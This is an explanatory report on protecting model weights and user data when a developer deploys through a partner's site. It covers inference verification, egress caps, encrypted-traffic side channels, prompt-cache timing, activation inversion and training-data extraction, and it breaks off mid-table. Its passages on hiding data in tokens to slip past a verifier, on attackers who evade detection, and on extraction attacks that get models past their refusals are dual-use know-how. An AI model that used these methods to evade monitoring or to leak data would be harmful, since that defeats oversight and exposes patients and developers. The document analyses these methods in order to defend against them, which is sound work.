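### Recomputing the answers

An egress cap limits E. Inference verification reduces q, and it relies on the fact that a model's answers are almost reproducible.

A model picks each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed. A second computer with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore pick the same tokens, but it sometimes doesn't because computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. In the experiments of Rinberg and colleagues, rounding could have changed the choice at only about 2% of tokens.

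In this design, a gateway between the inference server and the outside world logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server with a trusted copy of the model takes a random sample from the log and works out which token the model should have picked at each position. It can process a whole answer in one pass, which takes several times less computation than generating it. Security staff investigate any serious discrepancies.

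The verification server scores each token by estimating how likely ordinary rounding errors were to produce it with that seed. Tokens that score above a threshold are safe. A token below the threshold is "suspicious" if it was among the model's top few candidates before the random choice, and "dangerous" if it wasn't.

The defender can limit how much an attacker could steal undetected by counting the tokens that would pass the defender's check at each position. If only one token would pass, an attacker who wants to stay hidden must use it and can send no hidden data there. If two would pass, the attacker can send at most one bit. For example, a 100-token answer with two acceptable tokens at 2 positions and one at the other 98 can carry at most 2 hidden bits, whereas 100 tokens picked freely from a vocabulary of 100,000 could carry about 1,660. The defender can calculate this limit without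 knowing which hiding technique the attacker uses.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B), using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest, the check cut the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5% of the maximum, which makes theft more than 200 times slower. The table's q = 0.005 comes from this result. It is an upper bound, and a real attacker would probably send less, but the model has only 30 billion weights, and nobody has published the same test on a model with a trillion.

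The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻² (1%) for this result, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻² % (0.01%). The lower figure is probably correct, since the paper's graphs show the rate in percent and the abstract may have left out the percent sign.

The difference matters because the rate applies to each token, and the hospital's answers are about 1,500 tokens long. At 1%, the average honest answer would contain 15 tokens marked as dangerous. At 0.01%, about one answer in seven would contain at least one, so the security staff would still have to review about 1,400 answers a day.

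Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine the scores of many tokens. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested one simple way to use their method, which was to sound an alarm at the first dangerous token. They resampled real answers into streams of 250. The alarm went off in at least 98% of the honest streams, but never when the attacker worked without the seed.

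Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues propose a replacement that adds up weak evidence over many answers. The developer first measures how often honest answers contain mismatches of various sizes, including large ones that rounding errors rarely cause. During monitoring, a running score rises when such mismatches are more frequent than in the original measurements and falls when they aren't. An alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. The chance of any false alarm stays below 1% however long the monitoring runs, provided the prompts, model and software remain like those in the original measurements. The developer would need to measure again if the partner changed its software or a hospital started asking different kinds of questions.

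This detector caught every attacker who lacked the seed, usually within 6 to 14 answers. Attackers who had the seed could imitate honest mismatches more closely. On Qwen3-32B, the detector caught all such attackers when they leaked 0.026 bits per token, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it caught none within 250 answers when they leaked 0.030. Honest mismatches are about three times as common on the second model, which makes an attacker's harder to distinguish.

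Leaking 0.03 bits per token uses about a thousandth of the traffic, at four bytes of text per token. At that rate, an attacker would need nearly three years to copy 1 TB from a site that sends out 1 TB a day, or about 100 days with tenfold compression. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about six of the hospital's answers, and a thief who already has an encrypted backup of the weights needs only the key.

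*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that a verifier may not have to tolerate rounding errors. Software can reproduce a model's calculations bit for bit, even on a different type of NVIDIA chip, if it has the right details of the original set-up. An attacker could then no longer pass off altered outputs as rounding errors. The partner would still have to supply those details truthfully, and the verifier would still need a complete log.

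### What the checks take for granted

Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the inference server and little else. This assumption fits a developer with an intruder in its own data centre better than it fits a hybrid link. The table lists each of their assumptions and the ways it could fail at a partner's site.

| Assumption | How it could fail at the partner's site |
|---|---|
| The verification server runs the correct code | The partner administers the server and alters its results |
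| The log holds every prompt, answer and seed, unaltered | Some answers leave without an entry, or the entry differs from what the customer received |
| Nobody can predict or influence which answers the server checks | An insider learns the sample in advance |
| The seeds come from a trusted source | The partner chooses or influences them |
| The verification server doesn't leak the weights itself | It holds a second copy of the model, which the partner's staff can also reach |
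| Every outgoing answer matches an incoming request | The partner runs the gateway that does the matching |
| The attacker has no side channels, such as variations in timing | The partner's equipment carries the traffic and can alter its timing |
| The attacker has no unrestricted physical access | The partner's technicians maintain the machines |

The developer also has to decide where to put the verification server. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 will include at least one of them with 99% probability, no matter how many answers the site sends out. But a single altered answer may look honest, and including at least 100 altered answers with the same probability takes a sample of 12,460. Each item in the sample is a prompt with its answer, possibly about a patient, so putting the server in A would export some of the data that the hospital wants to keep in B. Putting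 it in B avoids this but places a second copy of the weights in a building the developer doesn't control.

Sampling also takes time. An attacker who can use all the traffic and compress the weights tenfold needs only 2.4 hours to steal them, so an overnight check would detect the theft after it was over. The gateway could instead hold each answer until it passes the check, but then the server would have to check every answer and customers would have to wait.

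### Compressing the answers

Another way to slow the attacker is to compress the legitimate traffic and lower the cap to match. Text compresses well, and generally better than weights do. The site compresses its answers before sending them, and a computer on the other side of the cap expands them.

Ordinary compression software such as gzip reduces most text to about a third of its size. A language model can reduce text like Wikipedia to about a tenth, because it predicts the next word well and predictable words take fewer bits to store. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, doubled the compression a language model achieves on chatbot conversations by giving it small add-ons trained on particular subjects. On contest mathematics, they first asked the large model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible, and the compressed result was 3% to 4% of the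 original size. Such a rewrite leaves out detail that some readers, such as doctors, might need.

If compression reduces the site's 1 TB a day to 100 GB, the minimum time to copy the model rises from one day to ten. The 200 days that verification provides stay the same, because verification limits the hidden data per token and exact compression doesn't change the number of tokens. An attacker can still get 5 GB a day past the check, so the lower cap mainly helps if verification fails. Compression is also difficult in practice because the computers on both sides must reproduce exactly the same predictions, and the rounding errors that complicate verification can also make decompression fail.

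The most extreme method resembles the game Twenty Questions. A small model attempts a problem, writes ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, and revises it using a large model's answers. The protected site can run a copy of the small model to work out the questions, so only the ten answers, one bit each, have to leave the site. With Claude Haiku as the small model and Claude Opus as the large one, ten answers recovered 23% to 72% of the performance gap between the two models on standard benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones.

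This result suggests that a volume cap may not also prevent distillation. Someone who wants the model's abilities doesn't need terabytes, because a few well-placed bits can correct a wrong approach. The 60 MB the hospital receives each day could hold 48 million sets of ten answers.

The percentages overstate what Opus contributed. The 72% comes from only 12 number theory problems, and Haiku recovered 67% on the same problems when it answered its own questions. On contest mathematics, Haiku did better without Opus. Opus also had the correct solutions. The experiment measured help with one problem at a time, which is different from training a student model.

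The campaigns against Claude are stronger evidence that a cap can't stop distillation. Alibaba collected an estimated 0.9 TB of answers between May and July, or about 10 GB a day, which is 1% of a 1 TB daily cap.

### Who runs the meter

A partner that owns the building could run the egress meter and the verifier itself. This would help against a rogue employee or an outside intruder, whom the partner presumably also wants to stop, but the developer would have only the partner's word that its own management would not take the weights. The developer could install and run the equipment instead, but the partner would still control the room, the power and probably the cables. OpenAI and Oracle would be in this position in G42's building in Abu Dhabi.

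*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway for two parties that distrust each other, designed for inspecting data centres under a future AI treaty. On a hybrid link, the developer would be the inspector and the partner would be the host.

The gateway is installed on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. It replaces the parts of each message's header that could carry a hidden signal, using random numbers that the two parties generate jointly, and it evens out the timing of messages. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the message's contents, and sends it to the inspector. A passive optical splitter, which has no processor to tamper with, gives the host a copy of everything the inspector receives, so the host can confirm that only hashes are leaving.

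Later, the inspector picks hashes at random and demands the original data, which a separate facility recomputes. If the host has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 such checks have a 96% chance of exposing it.

The host has to keep all the data behind the hashes for as long as the agreement requires. In the hospital's case, the partner might have to store every patient question for years. Cankaya and colleagues had not built the device but expected a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

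The cap can be lower if the meter measures the text before the software adds formatting. A chatbot that sends its answer word by word typically wraps each token in about 200 bytes of formatting, according to Cankaya and colleagues. A meter placed after this step would need a cap about 50 times higher than the text itself requires.

All these designs fail if the partner can send traffic around them. Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone physically monitors the site to rule out extra connections, and leave that problem to others. A partner that controls the network could connect a second cable, and E in the formula would become that cable's capacity. A 100-gigabit-per-second link, a typical size at the edge of a data centre, would carry 1 TB in 80 seconds.

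The developer would therefore need its own people or a trusted third party on site, with the right to inspect every connection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes tamper-evident taps nearer the chips, which both sides would examine before use. However, encryption between the chips can make the recorded traffic unreadable. A neutral data centre for recomputing the answers would also be hard to set up. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the parties might need years of joint work before they trusted its hardware.

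The partner's engineers may be able to take the weights without using the network. *CloakLM* (2026) describes attacks that read weights from memory or from the connections between chips, which a meter at the edge of the site would not detect. Its defence rearranges the weights in memory while the model runs, which makes a stolen copy harder, but not impossible, to reconstruct. Chips that prevent the operator from reading the weights would be a more direct remedy, although Thiergart and colleagues point out that the makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against.

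If the weights get out, the developer may be able to prove where they came from. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit mark in a model's weights to record the place and time of a theft. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one chip, and they could still read it after training the model further. Brown and colleagues did not test whether a thief who knew about the mark could remove it. A developer could give each partner a differently marked copy and use the mark as evidence in a dispute.

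## User data exposed to the side that runs the computation

A server that runs a model has to read the user's question as well as the weights. A thief may need months to move 1 TB of weights out under an egress cap, but a patient's file of a few kilobytes can leave in an instant. A hospital that uses the server therefore has to check who can read its data at each step.

### The path of one prompt

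Suppose a doctor asks the model whether a patient's medicines could be causing her new symptoms, and attaches the patient's notes. The request first reaches the hospital's gateway, a server that checks the doctor's identity and can remove names before anything leaves the building. The gateway may also store a copy of the request.

The gateway then sends the request over a connection encrypted with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects ordinary web pages. Network companies can see which computers are communicating, when, and how much they send, but can't read the text. This protection ends at the first machine that decrypts the traffic, which may not be the one that runs the model. Large sites often decrypt requests at a separate machine that distributes them among servers, and an aggregator normally has to decrypt them too.

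The inference server holds the prompt, the activations and the answer in memory while the model runs. Anyone who administers the server can read them unless a trusted execution environment prevents it. Afterwards, the server may keep some of the activations in a prompt cache so that it can respond faster to a later prompt that begins the same way.

Abuse monitoring can create another copy of user data. Automated classifiers check prompts and answers, and staff may read the flagged ones. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report gives an idea of how much staff can see. It describes a user who drafted parts of a grant application with Claude for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, and it lists those parts, from the central hypothesis to the dosing. If the developer runs its monitoring from country A, patient files will leave B even though the model runs in B.

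The periods in this table are typical ones, and a contract can change most of them.

| Stage | What is readable | Who can read it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's gateway | Prompt and answer | Hospital's IT staff | As long as the hospital chooses |
| Network | Addresses, sizes and timing | Network companies, and governments that tap the cables | As long as the observer keeps a recording |
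| Machine that decrypts the traffic | Prompt and answer | Partner, or an aggregator | Seconds, unless it keeps a log |
| Model memory | Prompt, activations and answer | Partner's administrators | Until the answer is complete |
| Prompt cache | Activations from the prompt | Partner's administrators; other customers indirectly | Minutes to hours |
| Abuse monitoring | Some or all prompts and answers | Whoever runs it, in A or B | Days to weeks, longer for flagged text |
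| Billing and error logs | Account, times, token counts, sometimes text | Partner and developer | Months or years |

A customer can sometimes negotiate zero retention, but Kim and Kang (2026) point out in *AlienLM* that the provider still receives and processes readable text, and that users can't verify its policies. Model owners also have reasons to refuse zero retention. Anthropic considers some retention necessary to offer its most advanced biology capabilities safely, and lists abuse of zero-retention arrangements among the ways state-linked researchers got around its controls.

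### What the API reveals by design

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists what a standard API already gives the customer along with the answer: the number of tokens used (including hidden reasoning tokens), the number that came from the cache, and the service tier. The provider has the same information for billing. It contains no text, so a promise to delete "content" may not cover it.

These figures can still reveal information about patients. If the hospital asks the model to reply with either "benign" or a full referral letter, the length of the answer reveals the result. A sudden rise in requests from the emergency department at 3 a.m. suggests an accident. A high cache count shows that someone recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

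Even an outsider without billing records can estimate the length of an answer from the time it takes. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes how Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie used this in 2024 to infer which language a model was translating into and which category it had chosen for a text.

### Reading encrypted traffic

TLS hides what a message contains but not how long it is. With the ciphers that most services use, the encrypted message is as long as the original plus a constant:

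encrypted size = original size + C

Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. If each message has 200 bytes of overhead and each of these words is a single token, "yes" takes a message of 203 bytes and "haemorrhage" one of 211. An observer can record the size of each message and the pauses between messages. In 2024 Weiss and colleagues showed that another language model can often reconstruct the answer from the token lengths alone.

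McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether the pattern also reveals the topic of a question, including when the provider sends several tokens at a time. They used 100 wordings of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They sent each wording 100 times to 28 commercial models and mixed in up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers only on message sizes and timings, and tested them on wordings the classifiers had not seen.

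On the paper's scale, guessing scores about 50% and perfect separation scores 100%. Thirteen models scored 98% or more, and 17 scored above 97%. (The paper's text lists 17 above 98%, which doesn't match its results.) Google's Gemini models scored 82% to 84%, and Amazon's Nova models scored 71% and 78%.

A real observer would encounter the topic much less often than the classifiers did. McDonald and Bar Or project that, with one relevant conversation for every 10,000 others, an observer could catch a fifth of the relevant conversations against 17 models with no false alarms. Their test was too small to establish this. Even if all 11,716 unrelated questions had served as test cases and none had caused a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1 in 3,900. At that rate, the observer would get about 13 false alarms for each conversation correctly caught, and only about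 7% of the flagged conversations would be on the topic.

McDonald and Bar Or advise reading these projections conservatively. They also expect an attacker to do better with more data or with several conversations from the same person, both of which an intelligence agency would have after watching one clinic for a year.

OpenAI responded by adding a field named "obfuscation" to each streamed message, filled with random text of varying length. According to Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post on the same research, Microsoft's Azure cloud later copied this fix, and Mistral and xAI also deployed protections. Other providers declined to make changes or never replied. McDonald and Bar Or measured how much three fixes reduced the classifiers' scores:

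| Fix | Model | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | GPT-4o mini on Azure | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly larger messages |
| Sending five tokens at a time | GPT-4o mini at OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Adding fake messages | GPT-4o mini at OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

The fixes helped GPT-4o mini unusually little, but sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested. Microsoft judges that, with padding, the attack is no longer a practical risk on Azure. That is more plausible than the small drop in the attack's score suggests, because small differences in the score matter a lot when the topic is rare. In the main experiment, the attack scored 93.4% against an Azure model without padding, but only 2.3% of the projected alarms were correct when the observer tried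 to catch a tenth of the relevant conversations.

Observers may also be able to identify which model a customer uses. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) reports 93.2% accuracy at this, which fell to 69.5% when the application reworded its prompts. The paper recommends disguising the whole traffic pattern, because an attacker can combine sizes, timing and bursts.

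The hospital could turn streaming off, which would leave only the total length and total time visible. But at 50 tokens a second, a doctor would wait 30 seconds for a 1,500-token answer. A more thorough fix is to send messages of equal size at a constant rate, even when there is nothing to send. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) reports that one such scheme, designed for web browsing, more than doubles the bandwidth used. It also describes schemes that used less bandwidth but failed because they disguised only size or only timing.

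A hospital that only exchanges text could handle the extra bandwidth on any office connection. Its answers total 60 MB a day, and sending a constant 10 kilobytes a second would raise that to 864 MB. But the developer would have to raise its egress cap to match, which would let a thief smuggle out about 14 times as much weight data. Random padding could also help a thief, because a compromised server could replace the random text with encrypted pieces of the weights, and recomputing the answer would not reveal this. The developer can avoid both problems by adding the padding on a separate machine, after the traffic has passed the meter.

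### Shared prompt caches

Before a model starts its answer, it computes activations for every token in the prompt. A prompt cache stores these activations, so the model starts answering sooner when a later prompt has the same opening. If different customers share the cache, one of them can infer from a fast response that another recently sent the same text.

An attacker who knew the hospital's standard referral form could fill in a name and a diagnosis, send it, and time the response. A fast response would suggest a correct guess. The text has to match from the first token, so the attacker must know everything that comes before the secret. This makes forms and templates more exposed than a doctor's free notes.

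*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used statistical comparisons of response times to look for shared caches. It found that seven API providers, including OpenAI, shared a cache among all their users. The timings also gave evidence about an OpenAI model's architecture, which had not been public.

Providers can fix this by giving each customer a separate cache, though this means repeating some computation. The hospital can also protect itself by starting all its prompts with the same secret random string. Its own prompts would still match one another, but an outsider's guess would fail at the first token.

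Separate caches stop working if the provider can't tell customers apart. An aggregator may send everyone's requests through its own account, and the provider would then put them all in one cache. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) investigates whether this happens at the aggregator OpenRouter. Fahey also warns that many caches leak through metadata. If the API reports how many tokens came from the cache, an attacker can detect a cache hit without timing the response.

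### Requests passed to a foreign model in secret

A hospital might choose a local model so that its data stays in B, but it has to trust that the operator is running that model. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that three Chinese developers had sent their customers' conversations to Claude.

Moonshot forwarded requests meant for its own model, Kimi, to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. One user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records about a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. An engineer building a system for a state-owned company revealed internal code and working passwords from several large Chinese firms.

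DeepSeek searched incoming requests for signs that they came from certain coding tools, such as Claude Code, and relayed some of those requests to Claude. The relayed requests included working credentials for a Russian government database, sent by someone handling data from an agency linked to the defence ministry.

Xiaomi answered its users with its own model but saved their sessions and later replayed them through Claude to produce training data. The sessions were in at least a dozen languages and contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people. Many users had reached Xiaomi through routing services popular in the United States and Europe, so some may not have dealt with Xiaomi directly.

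Anthropic is again the only source. It is well placed to know what arrived on its own servers, but it knows less about what the users had agreed to. It says it doesn't know whether Moonshot notified its customers. In most of these cases, the data went from a Chinese service to an American company that the users had no contract with.

Users had little chance of noticing because, as Song explains, the text of an answer doesn't reveal which model wrote it. Song proposes that the provider publish a cryptographic commitment to its weights and settings, then prove that each answer came from them. Checking a proof takes about 10 milliseconds, but producing one took 450 seconds of processor time for a model with only 0.6 billion weights. At the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass the check.

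Such a proof would help against a partner that secretly uses a different model. The hospital still wouldn't know where its data went, because the proof shows that the provider has a valid record of the computation, not which machine ran it. A proof about the answer also can't rule out that someone kept a copy of the question. To rule that out, somebody would have to monitor the partner's outgoing connections, which has the same difficulties as the egress meter.

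### Why activations are not anonymous

Split inference seems to avoid the problem, because the hospital runs the first few layers itself and sends the partner only activations. The developer has to give the hospital just a small part of the model's weights.

Activations are lists of numbers that a model's first layers compute from the prompt by fixed rules. Nikolaou and colleagues proved in 2025 that different prompts almost always produce different activations. A server that receives the activations and knows the first layers can therefore search for the prompt that produces them.

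Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, built such a search, which they call ActInv. Their attacker is the company that runs the server. It follows the rules and sends back correct answers, but it knows all the model's weights, including the layers on the customer's side, and tries to read the prompt. Trying every possible prompt would take far too long, so the attack works with the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model:

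1. It starts with a random list of numbers for each position in the prompt.
2. It runs these lists through the first layers and measures how far the result is from the activations it received.
3. It adjusts the lists to reduce the difference, and repeats this 2,000 times.
4. It replaces each list with the token whose own list is closest.

The second and third steps look for

h* = the h that minimises distance(F(h), a)

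where F stands for the first layers, a for the activations received, and h for the guessed lists.

Fan and colleagues tested the attack on ten models from the Qwen3 and Falcon families, most with 1 to 30 billion weights. They used general questions and real patient-doctor exchanges from the iCliniq collection, which averaged 112 tokens. With five layers on the customer's side and no added protection, the attack recovered 99.5% of the tokens in the medical texts on the largest model. The lowest figure for any model was 92%.

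On Qwen3-8B, the attack took about seven minutes per general question on one consumer graphics card, with questions averaging 36 tokens. With 50 cards, a partner could attack 10,000 such questions a day. Long patient files would take more computation, but a curious partner would hardly need to read them all.

Running more layers at the hospital makes recovery harder. Fan and colleagues measured this on their smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, after also setting the smaller half of the activations to zero:

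| Layers at the hospital | Tokens recovered, medical texts | Tokens recovered, general questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 97.0% |
| 4 | 95.3% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 91.2% | 85.5% |
| 6 | 85.2% | 77.1% |
| 7 | 75.8% | 69.8% |

Even when the hospital runs seven layers, three quarters of the medical tokens remain readable, and a reader can guess many of the missing ones. With each extra layer, the hospital also has to do more computation and receives more of the developer's weights. Better attacks may further reduce the benefit of adding layers, since Dong and colleagues developed one in 2025 specifically for deep layers.

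The hospital could also disturb the activations before sending them. Fan and colleagues tried adding random noise and zeroing the smallest values. They also developed a method called PriPert, which calculates which values to remove so that the attacker's reconstruction suffers most. GPT-4o graded the resulting answers from 0 to 4. These are the results for medical texts on Qwen3-0.6B with five layers on the customer's side:

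| Protection | Tokens recovered | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Noise with variance 0.0001 | 98.6% | 2.58 |
| Noise with variance 0.1 | 90.8% | 2.10 |
| Noise with variance 1 | 2.7% | 0.92 |
| Smallest 50% of values set to zero | 91.2% | 1.89 |
| Smallest 90% of values set to zero | 28.9% | 0.58 |
| PriPert, 50% of values removed | 36.3% | 2.17 |
| PriPert, 90% of values removed | 4.4% | 1.52 |

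Adding enough random noise to protect the prompt also ruins the answer. PriPert offers a much better trade-off, but a score near 2 means the answer has flaws, and few doctors would want a flawed answer about drug interactions. A larger model helps somewhat. On Qwen3-30B with half the values removed, the accuracy score was 2.68, down from 3.34 with a tenth removed, and the attack still recovered 44% of the tokens. Fan and colleagues found that specialised medical terms are easier to recover than ordinary words, so the recovered 44% probably includes much of what the patient would most like to hide.

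PriPert also takes about 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens. The hospital's 10,000 daily prompts, at 2,000 tokens each, would occupy one graphics card for about 24 hours a day.

A more basic problem with this form of split inference is that the server runs the last layers and picks each token of the answer, so it can read the answer without any attack. An answer that begins by discussing the side effects of HIV drugs, for example, reveals the subject of the hidden question.

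### Hiding the prompt before it leaves

The simplest protection is to remove identifying details at the gateway. With pseudonyms, "Anna Novak of Millbrook" becomes "Patient 1 of Town 1", and the gateway restores the real names in the answer. Filters based on fixed patterns catch phone numbers easily but miss a neighbour's name in a doctor's notes. A local language model can find more such details, as in the PAPILLON system, but Kim and Kang note that it leaves everything except explicit personal details exposed. A rare disease, an age and an admission date may be enough to identify someone, and the model often needs all three to give good advice.

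Randomly changing a prompt's wording works less well. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao et al., 2026) reports tests in which an attacker could still recover about 85% of the tokens from prompts altered this way by a method called Cape.

AlienLM replaces every token with a different one using a secret list. In Kim and Kang's example, "Hello World" becomes "Dear crazy;:;:". The customer fine-tunes the provider's model on text translated in the same way, so the model learns to read and answer in the new code. The gateway then translates the answers back. The provider never receives the list. Attackers recovered fewer than 0.22% of the tokens, even with the fine-tuned model's weights.

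The four models that Kim and Kang tested kept 82% to 87% of their original scores. These percentages overstate how much ability the models kept, because most of the tests are multiple choice and a model that guesses still gets some answers right. On MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, Llama 3 8B fell from 67% to 47%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost about half of its margin above chance. AlienLM is also a substitution cipher, in which the same token always has the same replacement, so every prompt gives an attacker more text in which to spot frequent tokens and common phrases. Kim and Kang don't claim a formal guarantee.

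Huang and colleagues' own system, Talaria, divides the work differently from ordinary split inference. A protected virtual machine, which the customer controls inside the partner's cloud, handles the steps that don't need the weights, including the choice of each token. It sends the multiplications by the weights to ordinary AI chips, but first it adds a random mask. If the secret number is 5, the weight is 3 and the mask is 100, the chip receives 105 and returns 315. The virtual machine subtracts 300, the effect of the mask, and gets the correct result of 15. For whole matrices this is

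(E + M)W − MW = EW

where E holds the activations, M the mask and W the weights. The answers are identical to those of the unprotected model, and the share of prompt tokens that an attacker could recover fell from 97.6% to 1.3%.

The equations in the paper cast doubt on that last figure. The virtual machine needs MW but has no access to W, so it builds every mask by mixing the rows of a base matrix whose product with W it obtained from the chips in advance. The base matrix has fewer rows than the model's width, so the masks can't point in every direction. If the width is 3 and the base matrix has two rows, for example, all masks lie in a plane, and the part of the data perpendicular to that plane reaches the chips unmasked. The partner knows the base matrix and could calculate this part and compare it with what each token would produce. Huang and colleagues assume in their security argument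 that the masks cover every direction, and the three attacks they tested do not appear to use this method.

Cryptographic methods rely less on the partner's good behaviour. With homomorphic encryption, a server computes on encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result that only the customer can decrypt. Huang and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding for large models. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) presents a protocol that divides the work between two servers and is 11 to 14 times faster than the best earlier system. Neither server's operator can learn anything about the question as long as the two don't cooperate, and the customer can check the result. The protocol works only for models whose weights are public. Putting one server in A and the other in B might help, since two companies under different governments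 have less opportunity to collude.

| Protection | What the partner can still see | Cost | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction and pseudonyms | Medical content and anything the filter missed | A local filter, and sometimes less useful answers | The remaining details don't identify the patient |
| AlienLM | Text in code, its length and its repetitions | Test scores 13% to 18% lower; a fine-tuned model for each list | The list stays secret and nobody breaks the code |
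| Split inference with PriPert | The answer and part of the prompt | Worse answers; 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens | Attackers have no better method |
| Talaria | Masked activations, token counts and timing | Some delay; same answers | The protected machine is secure, the masks cover everything, and the partner follows the protocol |
| Two servers | Nothing readable at either server | A second server; 179 MB of storage at the customer for a 70-billion-weight model | The weights are public and the servers don't collude |
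| Homomorphic encryption | Encrypted data, its size and timing | Too slow for large models | The customer keeps the key secret |

Pseudonyms are the easiest of these for the hospital to adopt, and they work with any model. Talaria would suit a closed model better than the two-server protocol, but Huang and colleagues assume that there are no physical attacks and that the partner follows the protocol. Either assumption could realistically fail in a building the partner owns.

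The developer may not welcome the stronger methods, because they would stop its classifiers from detecting distillation and other misuse.

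## Training data exposed by models, updates and fine-tuning services

Training data can stay on the partner's machines for years, whereas a prompt passes through in seconds. Suppose the hospital wants to train a model on 10,000 old discharge letters so that it can write new ones in the hospital's style. If the hospital uploads the letters to a fine-tuning service at the partner's site, the partner could read them, along with whatever the finished system stores, such as saved copies of the model and search indexes. If the hospital instead trains on its own machines and sends the partner only its updates to a shared model, the partner could try to reconstruct the letters from those updates. Anyone who can query the finished model might also get it to repeat the letters.

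The developer has training data to protect too, since the model may have memorised private or licensed text long before the hospital used it.

### Files, checkpoints and indexes

A fine-tuning service can read an uploaded file without any special technique, because it has to decrypt the file for training. A set of 10,000 letters at 4 kilobytes each totals only 40 MB, which is too little for an egress cap to stop. The service may also make copies that outlast the uploaded file, such as a version split into tokens, a sample set aside for testing, and excerpts in the logs of failed jobs.

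During training, the service regularly saves the weights in a checkpoint so that a crash doesn't waste the work. A partner that has a checkpoint can query it without rate limits or filters, and the queries won't appear in the developer's logs. The partner can also subtract one checkpoint from the next to see how training changed the weights in between.

A retrieval index is a searchable store of passages that software adds to prompts. GOV.UK Chat uses extracts from public web pages in this way, but a hospital's index might contain patient notes, usually stored as readable text. The hospital can quickly delete a passage from the index, but reliably removing it from the weights of a model trained on it generally requires training the model again without it.

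### Text that a model has memorised

A model has memorised a passage if training on it made the model give the passage an unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to write the passage out. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test for verbatim extraction. The tester takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly.

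Shorter matches prove little, because a good model can predict how a common phrase ends. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested this on Wikipedia passages with the open model OLMo 2 32B in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. For ten-token endings, the model's rate of reproducing text it had never seen was 24% of its rate for text from its training data. They therefore recommend always running the same test on comparable text from outside the training data.

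Membership inference attacks test only whether a particular record was in the training data. If a model was trained on letters from an HIV clinic, confirming that a patient's letter was included reveals the diagnosis. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, consider such attacks very unreliable on large language models, which are typically trained on each text once among trillions of tokens. The hospital's letters are probably more exposed, since fine-tuning often repeats a small file several times. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that methods that steer a model through its prompt perform competitively and are less vulnerable than methods that change its weights.

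A partner with the weights can test whether a text was in the training data much better than a customer can. For Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues calculated that a 50-token book passage could count as memorised even if the model's probability of generating it was as low as 10⁻²⁷. No customer could sample enough answers to see such a passage, but someone with the weights can calculate its probability in one pass. The partner could therefore test a letter it suspects was in the training data, even if nobody could get the model to write it.

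*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known extraction of training data from a commercial model. The team asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After a few hundred repetitions, the model often began producing other text, some of it copied from its training data. For $200, the team recovered over 10,000 distinct training passages, which it confirmed by searching 9 TB of public web text. The attack produced training data 150 times as often as ordinary use did. Memorised personal details, such as email addresses and phone numbers, appeared in 16.9% of the outputs that the team checked for them.

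When Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT the openings of passages it had already leaked, it completed only 3.5% of them exactly. A hospital that ran this ordinary test on its model could easily conclude that the letters were safe.

The repeated-word trick worked only on that model, but other methods have worked since. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, recovered thousands of training examples from commercial chatbots with two attacks that undo a model's safety training. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues gave four commercial models the opening words of the first Harry Potter book and repeatedly asked them to continue:

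| Model | Attempts needed to get past refusals | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
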